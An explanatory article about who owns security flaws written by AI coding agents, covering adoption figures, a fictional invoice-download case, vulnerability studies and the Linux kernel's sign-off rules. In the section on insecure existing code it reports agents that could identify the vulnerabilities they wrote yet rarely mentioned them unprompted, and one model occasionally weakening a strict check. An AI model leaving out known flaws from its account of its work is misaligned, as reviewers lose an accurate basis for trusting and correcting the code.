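# Who is responsible for security flaws written by AI coding agents

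## How agent-written code reaches production, and four meanings of owning a flaw

AI coding agents are programs that use large language models to read a project's code, edit files, run tests and submit changes with little step-by-step direction. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. The code they write sometimes contains vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker do something the software's owner did not permit, such as reading other people's records.

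Asking who owns a vulnerability can mean asking who caused it, who has to fix it, who has to explain it, or who pays. When a programmer wrote the faulty line and still worked on the product, that person was often the answer to most of these questions, and their employer was there to pay. When an agent writes the line, the answers are more likely to involve different people or companies, and a company can spend days arguing about one question while believing it is discussing another.

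### How much code agents write

Anthropic has reported the highest share of AI-written code among the large companies considered here. It said in its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing that Claude made over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, as Montoro reported in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The filing does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. It also does not give the share of that code that reached production (the live systems customers use) without human rework.

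Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a narrower measure, counting only code merged into the company's codebase. Claude wrote more than 80% of that code as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. According to a footnote, the company's leaders had already publicly estimated 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. Much of the apparent rise from 80% in May to 90% in September may therefore come from a difference in what Anthropic counted.

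At Google, AI generates 75% of new code and engineers approve it. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, gave that figure in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, as Kanchwala reported in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026). "AI-generated" is a broader term than "agent-written", since it can take in suggestions that a developer accepts while typing. (The distinction gets lost easily: Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, cite the same figure as agent-generated code.)

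JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide and found that between May and July 2026, 68% used coding agents at work every day and 90% at least weekly. JetBrains sells programming tools, so to keep its customers from dominating the result, it reweighted the answers by region, employment status, programming language and familiarity with its products. These figures don't show how much code agents write, since a developer who uses an agent every day might have it write a tenth of their code or nearly all of it.

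Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 225.8 million changes to public code on GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's software, to coding agents as of December 1, 2026. The total is rough because the units differ from agent to agent. It is also smaller than the 275 million changes GitHub was receiving in a single week by mid-2026, according to Anthropic. Presumably much agent work is in private projects or carries no mark that an outsider could count.

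Of all these figures, only Pichai's comes with a statement that a person approved the code.

### One change, from request to production

Nadia is a developer at a fictional company that sells billing software to medical clinics. In two typed sentences, she asks a coding agent to let clinics download an invoice as a PDF.

Her request is the first human action, and a team can already do without it. CircleCI, whose service builds and tests other companies' software, has an agent named Chunk that repairs failures. In a case study of the company, Anthropic reports that more than four in five Chunk tasks now start automatically when a failure occurs. Someone switched on the trigger earlier, but no one requests each repair.

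The agent then works in the repository, which holds the project's code and its history. Sun and colleagues describe a loop in which the language model calls tools that open files, edit them and run commands, and each tool's output is added to the text the model is working from. This lets the agent look for similar code to reuse, build the program, read the compiler's error messages and try again. In the invented case, it finds an older function that lets any logged-in user download a price list, and it models the new function on that one. The new code checks that the user has logged in but not that the invoice belongs to the user's clinic, so anyone with an account can change the invoice number in the web address and read another clinic's invoice.

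Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates how much of this someone like Nadia would have decided, based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). Each prompt led to around ten agent actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The study left out sessions that ran without a person in the conversation, which are a substantial part of total use, so the human share of decisions across all agent work is probably lower.

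A permission check can be part of the plan or an execution decision. If Nadia had written "only for the clinic's own invoices", the check would have been part of the plan. She thought it too obvious to mention, so it became an execution decision, which people mostly leave to the agent.

Automated checks run next. The agent writes and runs tests, which pass because they check only that a clinic can download its own invoice, not whether it can fetch another clinic's. The company also uses static analysis, which checks code without running it. It recognizes known dangerous patterns well, such as text from a web form that goes straight into a database query. It has more trouble with this flaw because the rule that one clinic may not read another's invoices appears nowhere in the code. A test that attacked the running program would have caught the flaw, if somebody had thought of the attack. Sun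 and colleagues use such tests in their experiments, and they note that a successful attack proves that a vulnerability exists, but a failed one doesn't rule out others. At this stage, people mainly choose beforehand which checks a change must pass.

The agent saves its work as a commit, a recorded set of changes with an author, a date and a message. The message can end in a commit trailer, a structured line such as "Co-authored-by" that names the people or tools that took part. The agent then opens a pull request, which proposes the change for review before it joins the main code and holds the discussion about it. Agents now open many pull requests. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) draws on a collection of 33,596 that five agents had authored on GitHub. Nadia could have read the change before it went out under the company's name, or let the agent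 submit it unread. After a public conversation with the team that builds Claude Code, the programmer Simon Willison noted that an assistant staff address in the workplace chat program Slack lands 65% of the team's product engineering pull requests.

Most companies expect a person to do the review. In the invented company, Nadia's colleague Paul reads the pull request, sees clean code and passing tests, and approves it. He misses the flaw because he is looking for mistakes in the code as written, and the flaw is something left out of it.

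Software can take over part or all of Paul's job. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. The company wanted one because its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review had become a bottleneck. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* gives an example about an insurer's customer portal, in which the reviewer flags as important that the new code would write the policyholder's name into a log when a request fails.

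Whether a person must also approve the change depends on how the team configures the repository. The team can require approval from a human owner of the affected files, cancel that approval whenever new commits arrive, and forbid anyone to bypass the rule, or it can require none of this. According to Willison, the Claude Code team bases the type of review on risk, with people still reviewing critical changes by hand while the team increasingly relies on automated review for the product's "outer layers". Whoever draws that boundary might consider an invoice download an outer layer.

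After approval, a person can merge the pull request into the main code, or the repository can do so automatically once the required checks pass. Many teams use a squash merge, which first combines the pull request's commits into one. This keeps the history short but can make the trailers less accurate.

Deployment puts the merged code on the servers that customers use. In the invented company, a separate platform team runs those servers, and its pipeline deploys all merged code several times a day. No one on the platform team has heard of the invoice feature. A more cautious team would have someone approve each release.

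Agents can even start the next change themselves. In Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to organizing the software development life cycle around agents, agents monitor the live system. If a measurement leaves its permitted range, they diagnose the problem and write up the finding as a new statement of intent, the document from which the next change begins. The playbook also has approval gates, and each stage leaves a file in the repository, from the original intent through the plan and the code to the incident record, so the commit history doubles as an audit trail. That trail will show whether anyone reviewed a change, but it doesn't ensure that someone does.

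### When somebody finds the flaw

Four months later, a clinic's bookkeeper mistypes an invoice number and sees a stranger's bill. The company now has to deal with a vulnerability, and security staff have standard terms to describe it.

A CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) is a class of weakness. This flaw is CWE-862, missing authorization, as the same kind of flaw would be in any other program. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public identifier of one vulnerability in one product. An advisory is the published notice that describes a vulnerability and its fix, so that users know what to install. Companies often don't request a CVE when they fix a flaw in a service that only they run. But if some clinics installed the billing software on their own machines, they would need the advisory to learn that they had to update.

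None of these records has to name whoever made the mistake. A CWE classifies the type of flaw, and a CVE and an advisory identify the affected product. For the rest, the company has to look at its own history and rules.

### Four meanings of owning it

Suppose the invented company has two rules: whoever runs a service keeps it safe, and whoever approves a change answers for it. The bookkeeper's discovery then leads to four places.

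| Meaning | The question | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Whose action put the flaw in the code? | The agent, working from Nadia's request |
| Duty to fix | Who must repair it? | The platform team |
| Answerability | Who must explain to the organization why it happened and what will change? | Paul |
| Liability | Who bears the legal and financial consequences? | The company |

The origin of a flaw is a fact that the company can discover but can't assign. People can still disagree about it, because the agent wrote the function but Nadia left out the one sentence that might have prevented the flaw. The origin can also go back further, since Sun and colleagues found that agents write vulnerable code more often when similar code already in the repository is insecure. If the price-list function had contained a security flaw, part of the origin would lie with whoever wrote that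 function, perhaps years earlier and by hand.

The duty to fix and answerability come from company rules, so another company could make Nadia answer for everything her agent submits, or send every repair to the team that asked for the feature. Searching the commit history for the person with the duty to fix is therefore a mistake, though a common one. The history shows who changed the code, but not who has the knowledge, access and working hours to repair it today. The repair also doesn't need to wait until someone finds out who introduced the flaw, because the code is equally vulnerable either way.

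An agent can explain a flaw in its code, but that is not enough to make it answerable. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to account for vulnerable code they had written, the agents attributed the choice to following other code in the repository in 76.5% of cases. Such explanations are useful to an inquiry, but answerability also includes saying what will change. The agent has no authority to change its own instructions or the company's review rules, and no position to lose if nothing improves. Paul, or Paul's manager, has at least some of that authority and a position to lose.

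Liability is the meaning that outsiders care about most. A clinic whose bills leaked has a contract with the company, not with Paul, and how much of the cost the company can pass on to the agent's vendor depends on contract and law. The company employs the people, chose the agent and sells the product, so it seems right to say that the company owns the flaw as far as the clinic is concerned. That still doesn't settle which person inside the company has to add the missing check.

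The case changes if an automatic trigger starts the task, an automated reviewer passes the change, and the repository merges it without human involvement. The agent still wrote the code, the platform team still runs the service, and the company still answers to the clinics. Only Paul's place in the table is empty. No one approved the change, so the rule that the approver answers for it applies to no one. Whoever switched on the trigger or configured the merge is a candidate, but that person may have done so a year earlier, for thousands of changes, with no particular one in mind.

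## How often agents introduce security flaws, and why studies disagree

A company that lets agents write its code would like to know how often they make mistakes like the one in the invoice download. Published figures run from under 2% to 91%. Much of that range comes from the denominator, since one group of researchers counts commits and another counts whole applications. They also differ on what a flaw is. Some accept a scanner's warning, while others attack the running program and count only the attacks that work. (Counts of CVEs linked to AI tools are different again, because somebody has to find a flaw and trace it before it can appear in them.)

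### Code written to order

The earliest figures come from autocomplete tools. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, which then suggested code as a developer typed, on tasks prone to known weaknesses, and found that about 40% of its completions were vulnerable. Perry and colleagues reported in 2023 that developers with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code than developers without one. Both results are now mainly of historical interest because the tools didn't explore repositories, run tests or submit changes, and newer models have replaced the ones they used.

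Veracode, a company that sells code scanning and repair, has kept running a similar test on newer models. In the version described in its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), a model receives a comment describing what a function should do and has to complete the function. Both a secure and an insecure version would work, and the instructions don't mention security. There are 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four weaknesses, and Veracode judges the results with its own scanner.

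Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports an average pass rate of 56% in July 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scoring highest at 68%. Pass rates vary widely by type of flaw. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives 83% for SQL injection, where a user's text becomes part of a database command, and 87% for choosing a sound encryption algorithm. The rate is 15% for cross-site scripting, where an attacker's text runs as a program in another user's browser, and 12% for log injection, where a user can forge entries in the program's log. A test of only the first two would have produced a pass rate of about 85%, and a test of only the last two about 14%. The 56% average therefore depends at least as much on Veracode's mix of tasks as on the models.

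Veracode concludes that security has stalled and recommends its own products as part of the remedy, though this commercial interest doesn't make the finding false. The average covers more than 100 models tested since the program began, so new models can't change it much, but the spring update also compares models by release date and finds little improvement. The best score has even fallen since the October 2025 round, when GPT-5 Mini reached 72% and GPT-5 reached 70% (Veracode, 2025). Veracode tested bare models rather than agents, so they couldn't read the rest of a project or run the code and revise it.

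### Programs that researchers attack

A scanner's result doesn't show whether anyone could exploit the code. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested this by attacking programs that models wrote. It gave models 392 tasks, each to write the server side of an application, and checked which programs worked. The best model of early 2025, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct code for 60% of the tasks. On average, prepared attacks succeeded against more than half of each model's correct programs.

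*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents, rather than models alone, on 186 feature requests in large existing projects. None of the requests mentioned security. The best combination of agent and model, which used Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57% of the tasks but working and secure code for only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable.

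*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test of this kind, evaluated newer agents and found a similar gap. The researchers started with 150 vulnerabilities in real projects. They removed the code that had contained each one and asked an agent to write it again from a description of only what the code should do. For each vulnerability, they created a small task (fill in a function), a medium one (write a file) and a large one (rebuild part or all of the program), for 450 in total. Hidden tests checked whether the result worked and whether a known attack still succeeded.

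Five of the six agents produced working code for roughly 90% of the tasks, and the sixth did so for 73.6%. Claude Fable 5 had the best security result, with code that was both working and secure for 25.1% of the tasks. A developer would notice little wrong with one of the failures, in which Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had to rebuild a feature that imports files. Kimi-K3 tested its own work with 33 checks, and its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests. The code failed all four security tests because it read uploaded files with a loader that creates whatever program objects the file specifies. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe version of the same loader.

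The agents did best on memory safety, where the missing check usually belongs right next to the code the agent is writing. Across the six agents, 34.3% of those attempts produced code that worked and was secure. The share was 18.3% for access control, which includes the invoice flaw, and 0.7% for exposure of private information. In these last two categories, the description doesn't say who may see what, and the agent would have to think about how people will use and attack the program.

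Wu and colleagues also reran four of the agents with one extra sentence asking for secure code. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, two others gained about 16 points each, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 1.1. These gains suggest that the main results understate how well agents would do for a team whose standing instructions already ask for secure code. But most of the code still failed, and scores for information exposure remained among the lowest.

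None of this shows that agents are worse than people. Zhao and colleagues used only features that a human programmer had once implemented insecurely, so those programmers would score 0% on the same test. Wu and colleagues also started from vulnerable code, and they selected most of their cases to favor the hardest ones, with large projects and long fixes. Their benchmark is good for comparing agents and finding which weaknesses all of them fail on, but it can't measure how often agents introduce flaws in ordinary work.

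*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) came closer to ordinary work by auditing applications that were live on the internet. Vibe coding means describing software in plain language and letting an agent write nearly all of it. The researchers collected 9,041 applications in which AI tools had authored at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. Of these, 984 were live web applications, and the researchers picked 200 of those at random.

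Four automated audits of each application produced 11,150 reports, which the researchers reduced to 2,125 by merging duplicates. An agent then traced whether an attacker's input could reach each suspected flaw and tried a harmless version of the attack, which left 1,287. Two researchers examined each of these and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one of these vulnerabilities. The researchers rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities critical or high in severity. The largest category, broken access control, affected 64% of the applications.

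Many of the flaws came from work that an agent started but didn't finish. In one application, an agent added a check on access keys to a new group of web addresses but left 11 older addresses unprotected. In another, the login code contained a note to add password verification later, but nobody added it.

The 91% is a rate per application, and the typical application in the larger collection has more than 8,000 lines. The audited sample contained 0.41 vulnerabilities per thousand lines. If flaws were spread evenly at that density, about 2.5% of 60-line changes would contain one.

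### Pull requests and commits in real projects

Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026), in *AIDev*, collected 932,791 pull requests that five agents had authored in public GitHub projects by August 1, 2025. According to Siddiq and colleagues, the collection identifies agents' work by the agents' own accounts, labels that agent platforms attach, and traces in the commits. Agent work that a developer submitted without any of these isn't in the data. Siddiq and colleagues used a smaller set of 33,596 pull requests, which includes review comments and code changes and covers 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars (roughly GitHub's version of bookmarks). OpenAI's Codex accounts for 21,799 of these pull requests and Claude Code for only 459.

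Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, added 4,027 pull requests by people to the smaller set, for a total of 37,623. Kraishan took these from projects that also received agent pull requests, during the same months, and capped the number from each project. The two groups are still only loosely matched, because the 810 projects with human pull requests account for only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests. The remaining 71% came from other projects.

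Kraishan searched the added lines for security smells, which are patterns, such as a password written directly into the code, that often accompany a vulnerability but don't prove that anyone could exploit it. The search covered eight classes of weakness in three programming languages, so it could use only 8,933 of the pull requests. Kraishan found at least one smell in 2.9% of the 7,708 pull requests by agents and 4.6% of the 1,225 by people. Most of the difference came from agents less often writing passwords and keys into the code and less often using commands that execute text as a program.

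Claude Code was the exception, with smells in 9.5% of its pull requests (about 23 of 241). Its pull requests were also far longer than anyone else's, so each had more code in which a smell could appear, and Kraishan flags size as a confound. Comparing smells per line doesn't solve the problem, because most pull requests have no smells whatever their length, so ranking them by density mostly repeats the comparison of how many have any. A fair test would compare Claude Code with other authors on changes of the same size and kind, but 241 pull requests are too few for much of that.

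Kraishan also followed merged changes for 90 days to see how often projects reverted (undid) them. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means that agents' changes were reverted less often than people's. Where the interval includes 1, chance could explain the difference.

| Author | Pull requests | Median lines changed | Reverted within 90 days | Odds ratio against people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
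| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 63 | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44–0.57) |
| Devin | 4,827 | 61 | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11–1.54) |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 76 | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93–1.31) |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 96 | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79–1.25) |
| Claude Code | 459 | 495 | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60–1.36) |
| People | 4,027 | 52 | 11.5% | – |

Codex and Devin clearly differ, and Kraishan reasonably warns against treating "AI-generated code" as one category. But the products themselves may not cause the difference, because different teams use them for different jobs. Reverts are also weak evidence about security. A project may undo a change because it broke something or because plans changed. Kraishan also identified reverts by the wording of commit messages, so the count misses flawed code that somebody rewrote without mentioning a revert.

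Reviewers gave Copilot's pull requests the most attention, averaging 3.6 human reviews and 0.43 requests for changes each. Claude Code's waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours compared with one to four hours for the other agents', possibly again because of the pull requests' length. These measures have no human baseline, and the review records cover only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests but 51.2% of Copilot's.

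All of this evidence is also old by the field's standards. Kraishan published in September 2026, but the pull request data ends in July 2025, before any of the models that Wu and colleagues tested came out.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,579 commits that carried the mark of one of five AI tools, using data up to early 2026. The researchers ran scanners on the affected files before and after each commit, and counted an issue against a commit only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed. By that measure, 5,142 commits, or 1.7%, introduced a security issue. The AI commits introduced about one and a half times as many security issues as they fixed.

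The figures of 1.7% of commits and 2.9% of pull requests are not far apart, since a pull request in the detailed AIDev set contains about 2.6 commits on average. The two collections differ a lot in other ways. In the newer one, Claude has 138,249 commits, more than any other tool. The study by Liu and colleagues has no human baseline, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

The security issues they found aren't proven vulnerabilities either. More than a third come from one scanner rule about joining file paths, which is dangerous when an attacker controls part of the path. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues of all types by hand and found that 85.9% were real. Of the tracked issues, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code, but that figure covers every type, and nearly nine in ten of the issues were about maintainability.

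Farhad and Dass (2026), in *LLMVul*, used an even smaller unit, the single function, and found a higher rate. At least two of their three detection tools flagged 7.2% of 21,430 C and C++ functions from commits with signs of AI authorship. The languages probably explain much of the higher rate. C and C++ leave much memory management to the programmer, and many of the tools' warnings concern commands that are dangerous only if used carelessly.

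### When the existing code is already insecure

Sun and colleagues measured how strongly insecure code in a project affects what an agent writes next by keeping the task the same and changing only the surrounding code.

They scored each experiment by the share of attempts that were both correct and secure. For a given set of surrounding code C, the measure is

passˢᵉᶜ(C) = average over tasks and attempts of [ pass × sec₁ × sec₂ × … × secₙ ]

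Here "pass" is 1 if the code works and 0 if it doesn't. Each "sec" is 1 if all the attacks for one class of weakness fail, and 0 if any succeeds. A single 0 makes the product 0, so a working program that resists every attack but one scores the same as a program that does nothing.

The 96 backend tasks come from a collection that *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) introduced, in which a language model generates the tasks, tests and attacks. Sun and colleagues selected 24 applications and had agents write each one in four programming frameworks. The project folder held either nothing else or up to five finished applications that the new one didn't need. These finished applications came in secure and insecure versions. GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each task three times in each setting.

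For the other experiment, the researchers built 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects. They removed code at the site of a known memory-safety vulnerability and asked the agent to fill the gap. They also edited similar code elsewhere in the project so that one version included the relevant safeguard (for example, a check that data fits into the space reserved for it) and the other lacked it. They tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in addition to the three other models, and each model made five attempts at each task. An attempt succeeded if the project compiled and a known attack didn't trigger the flaw, which is a much weaker test of whether the code works than the one used in the backend tasks.

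Insecure neighbors lowered the secure-and-correct rate in the backend tasks by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbors. Secure neighbors raised the rate, so the gap between insecure and secure neighbors was 7.8 points. The 7.8 is the figure comparable to the average gap of 35.4 points between insecure and secure projects in C and C++.

The remaining difference is large, and Sun and colleagues suggest that it comes from how much the task depends on the surrounding code. The backend agents could ignore the neighboring code, but an agent filling a gap in a C program has to read the code around it. The kind of flaw matters too, since the effects were small and inconsistent when the neighboring code had weaknesses of a type that couldn't occur in the new application.

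Instructions changed the size of the effect but didn't remove it. Without added instructions, the gap between secure and insecure surrounding code in the C and C++ projects ranged from 25 to 49 points across the five models. Telling agents to follow the project's structure and style widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. Many teams would sensibly give that instruction, but it makes things worse in an insecure codebase. Warning agents not to bring in bugs from existing code, or giving them a general reminder about security, narrowed the gap to between 11 and 32 points. In the backend tasks, however, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure surrounding code, compared with the instruction to follow the project's style. Agents seem to have relied less on all the existing code rather than avoiding only the bad parts.

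After three of the models had written vulnerable code, the researchers asked them whether it contained any bugs. On average, the models identified the exact vulnerability in 69.9% of cases, so ignorance doesn't explain most of these flaws. The 76.5% of explanations that pointed to other code came from separate copies of these conversations, and that code had a similar vulnerability. Unless asked, the agents rarely mentioned a problem. Claude Opus 5.5 raised a concern about the flaw in its closing message in 11.8% of vulnerable cases, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three models never did.

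A model's later explanation may not describe what caused its choice. The controlled comparison is better evidence that copying happens, since only the surrounding code changed. But it doesn't measure how often copying happens in practice, because the researchers chose places with similar code elsewhere in the project and edited that code to make the contrast clear. A typical task may have no similar code nearby.

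### Whose flaw is a copied flaw?

Suppose a programmer left a bounds check out of a function in 2019, and this year an agent copies the function's structure for a new feature. The code now has a second vulnerability, which originated with the agent. The company would still want to know whether the agent would have made the same mistake without the old function.

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of its attempts when the surrounding C and C++ code was secure and in 42% when it was insecure, so it failed 9 times per 100 attempts in secure code and 58 times in insecure code. If every task that fails in secure code would also fail in insecure code, the insecure code made the difference in 49 of the 58 failures, or 84%. That figure is an average, and no one can identify the 49 failures. For a flaw in a particular project, the company has only a probability and the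 agent's own explanation.

Besides the person who left out the original check, responsibility may lie with someone who wrote the instruction to follow existing conventions, which strengthened the effect in the experiment, or someone who knew about the old flaw and postponed the repair. Occasionally a person orders the flaw directly. Deng and colleagues found a project whose instruction file included an order to store a secret key in the code, disguised with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a fixed amount. The agent followed the instruction. The researchers could attribute only 9 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities to instructions like this, but they could see only instructions that had survived in the project.

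The flawed code an agent copies can also come from outside the company. Security experts working with Wu and colleagues examined failed attempts and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reproduced the original public version of the code from memory, including its vulnerability. GPT-5.6 Sol occasionally even replaced a strict check with a lenient one. When a model reproduces a vulnerability from memory, the company's own history contains no earlier copy of it. Someone outside the company wrote it first, and it reached the company through the training data of a model that the company didn't build.

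In the invoice download, by contrast, the older price-list function was correct, and the mistake was applying its rule to invoices. Sun and colleagues didn't test this situation, in which the agent copies sound code into a place where it becomes unsafe. Searching for earlier mistakes wouldn't help the company here, because there was no earlier flaw. When an agent has copied a flaw, that search is essential, because repairing only the new function leaves the old one for the next agent to copy.

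### Why laboratory and field results differ

Kraishan's finding of smells in 2.9% of agent pull requests is compatible with the result of Wu and colleagues' test, in which even the best agent failed about three times out of four to write code that both worked and was secure.

Wu and colleagues set only tasks in which somebody had already made a serious security mistake. Ordinary pull requests also correct documentation and adjust page layouts. If, hypothetically, one pull request in 25 involved code where such a mistake could happen, and agents got 70% of those wrong, 2.8% of all pull requests would contain a flaw. A very high failure rate on sensitive tasks is therefore compatible with a low rate overall. For a company, the overall rate is more useful for estimating the total number of flaws, and the rate on sensitive tasks is more useful for deciding how carefully to check a change to its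 login page.

Detection methods also differ in which flaws they find. Kraishan's eight classes don't include missing authorization, so Nadia's invoice download would have counted as clean, even though access control was the largest category of flaw in the applications that Deng and colleagues attacked. More elaborate scanners miss flaws too. Farhad and Dass cite a 2026 study in which six standard tools together detected only 7.6% of vulnerabilities that researchers had mathematically proved to exist. Pattern searches can also report flaws that don't exist. One of Kraishan's early patterns matched ordinary references between files, which inflated the count for that class of weakness about 150-fold before he corrected it.

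Such errors cancel out when the same search covers agents and people only if both make the same kinds of mistakes. If agents wrote fewer passwords into the code but forgot more permission checks, Kraishan's comparison would show only the improvement. His result is decent evidence that agents in early 2025 produced fewer of the patterns he searched for, but much weaker evidence that their code was safer.

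People also choose what to give an agent. Siddiq and colleagues describe how a maintainer assigns Copilot a specific issue from the project's list. The maintainer might give it a small, well-described bug and leave the redesign of the login system to a colleague. Human pull requests would then contain more smells because people did the riskier work. Kraishan acknowledges that he can't tell from his data whether agents were more careful or had easier assignments. Benchmarks avoid this problem by giving every agent the same tasks, but those tasks may not resemble anyone's actual work.

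Finally, code in real projects has usually had some checking before a researcher sees it. Kraishan's smell counts include unmerged pull requests, but they would miss a hardcoded password that a reviewer spotted and the agent then removed. Benchmarks generally grade the agent's work before anyone else has reviewed or changed it. The applications that Deng and colleagues studied probably had little review, since the typical one went from first to last commit in about eight days, and the results are closer to those from benchmarks. This is consistent with review removing many flaws, although Deng and colleagues also searched much harder for them. Review and scanning are likely to remove the obvious flaws first. The flaws left in merged code are then mostly ones that the reviewer and the scanner didn't recognize, and a researcher who later runs a similar scanner will tend to miss them too.

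## Naming a responsible person before the code is merged

Some flaws get past both the reviewer and the scanner, and it is easier to agree on who is responsible for them before a merge than after a leak. Asking Nadia and Paul in the week of the merge who was checking which clinic could see which bills would have shown that each assumed the other was doing it. Asking them four months later starts an argument over who was responsible.

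### Five candidates

Nadia, who instructed the agent, is the strongest candidate to be held responsible. She knew what the feature was for, chose to give it to an agent and could have asked for the missing permission check. Naming her also gives her a reason to read the change before she passes it on. But naming the requester is impossible when a task starts automatically, as most of CircleCI's repairs do, and it works badly when the requester can't judge the result. For example, someone in sales could have typed Nadia's two-sentence request, but holding that person responsible for the missing check wouldn't get it written.

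Paul was the last person who could have stopped the change, and he had not already decided that it was finished. He also had less time with it than Nadia did and knew less about what she wanted. Some reviewers have too much to read. Tom's Hardware reported in *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* that a reviewer of the kernel's memory management code stepped down over the volume of poor AI-generated submissions. If the company held only reviewers responsible, Nadia would have less reason to check her agent's work, and Paul would have more of it to check.

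The team that maintains the component will still be there when the flaw turns up, with the access and knowledge to repair it. That is a strong reason to make it responsible for fixing the flaw, but a weak reason to make it explain the flaw, since the platform team could describe only how it had deployed the invoice download.

A security team knows how attackers work and sees every product, so it is the group most likely to notice that agents keep omitting the same check. But the billing staff better understand business rules such as the one that bars a clinic from reading another's invoices. Security teams are also usually small, and one that had to approve everything would either delay the company's work or stop reading the code closely.

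The last candidate is the agent's maker. Only the maker can change the model, and an improvement to it reaches every customer. But the maker doesn't know what Nadia left out of her request and has no say over the merge. Its contract may also limit its liability, and none of its employees will attend the company's meeting about the leak.

These claims are compatible as long as the company separates the four meanings of ownership. It can make Nadia responsible for the change, Paul for the decision to accept it, and the maintaining team for the repair. Making all five responsible for everything would be worse than naming one, since each could reasonably expect another to have checked.

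### The Linux kernel's rule: the submitter signs

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, made the person who submits a change responsible for it. They work for many companies or for none, so they have no common employer to settle responsibility afterwards. At a summit in 2025, the maintainers, who decide what enters each part of the kernel, agreed that human accountability was non-negotiable and that they didn't want purely machine-generated submissions. The written policy was introduced with Linux 7.0, as It's FOSS reported in *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

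A Linux kernel patch (a proposed change) needs a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name. By adding it, the person certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to contribute the code under the kernel's license. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding this line, because only humans can legally certify the statement. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the license and take full responsibility for the contribution. An agent may find a bug, write and test a fix, commit it and look up which maintainers should receive it, but it must never send anything itself.

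Requiring a named person before the merge deals with the automatic trigger, since a patch that follows the rules can't reach a maintainer until someone has put their name to it. But that person legally certifies only their right to submit the patch, which they could do truthfully even if it were full of security flaws. The duty to review comes from the policy, and maintainers can enforce it by rejecting patches. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, in the Linux kernel documentation, tells contributors to submit only what they understand and can defend, and lets maintainers reject anything else without detailed review. A maintainer can also ask the submitter to explain the change further, but this is a weaker test than it used to be because the submitter can get the explanation from the agent.

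Under the guidelines, contributors should also disclose which tools they used, which parts of the work those tools affected and how they tested the result. They should include their prompts if a few prompts produced most of the code. Spelling corrections and mechanical changes such as renaming a variable are exempt.

For most of 2026, the kernel project also asked developers to add an "Assisted-by" line to the commit message whenever an AI tool had contributed. Many left it out, some because they didn't know about the rule and others on purpose. About 10% of the 18,533 non-merge commits in Linux 7.3, up to its seventh test release, had the line, although developers believed that AI use was much wider, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Corbet (2026) noted in *coding-assistants*, a proposal to simplify the lines, that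 at least one maintainer was deleting them before applying patches. In October, Sasha Levin, the developer who had pushed for a written policy in 2025, proposed dropping the requirement, and by early November it had been removed from the documentation.

Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, argued in the same discussion that developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use, and that the project shouldn't ban particular tools. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a hostile blog post, quotes a report by the news site LWN that maintainers still want to know how a patch was made, but want that information in the cover letter (the email that introduces a set of patches) instead of the permanent record of the change. LPAR objects that it will then be hard to tell whether an AI tool wrote a defect.

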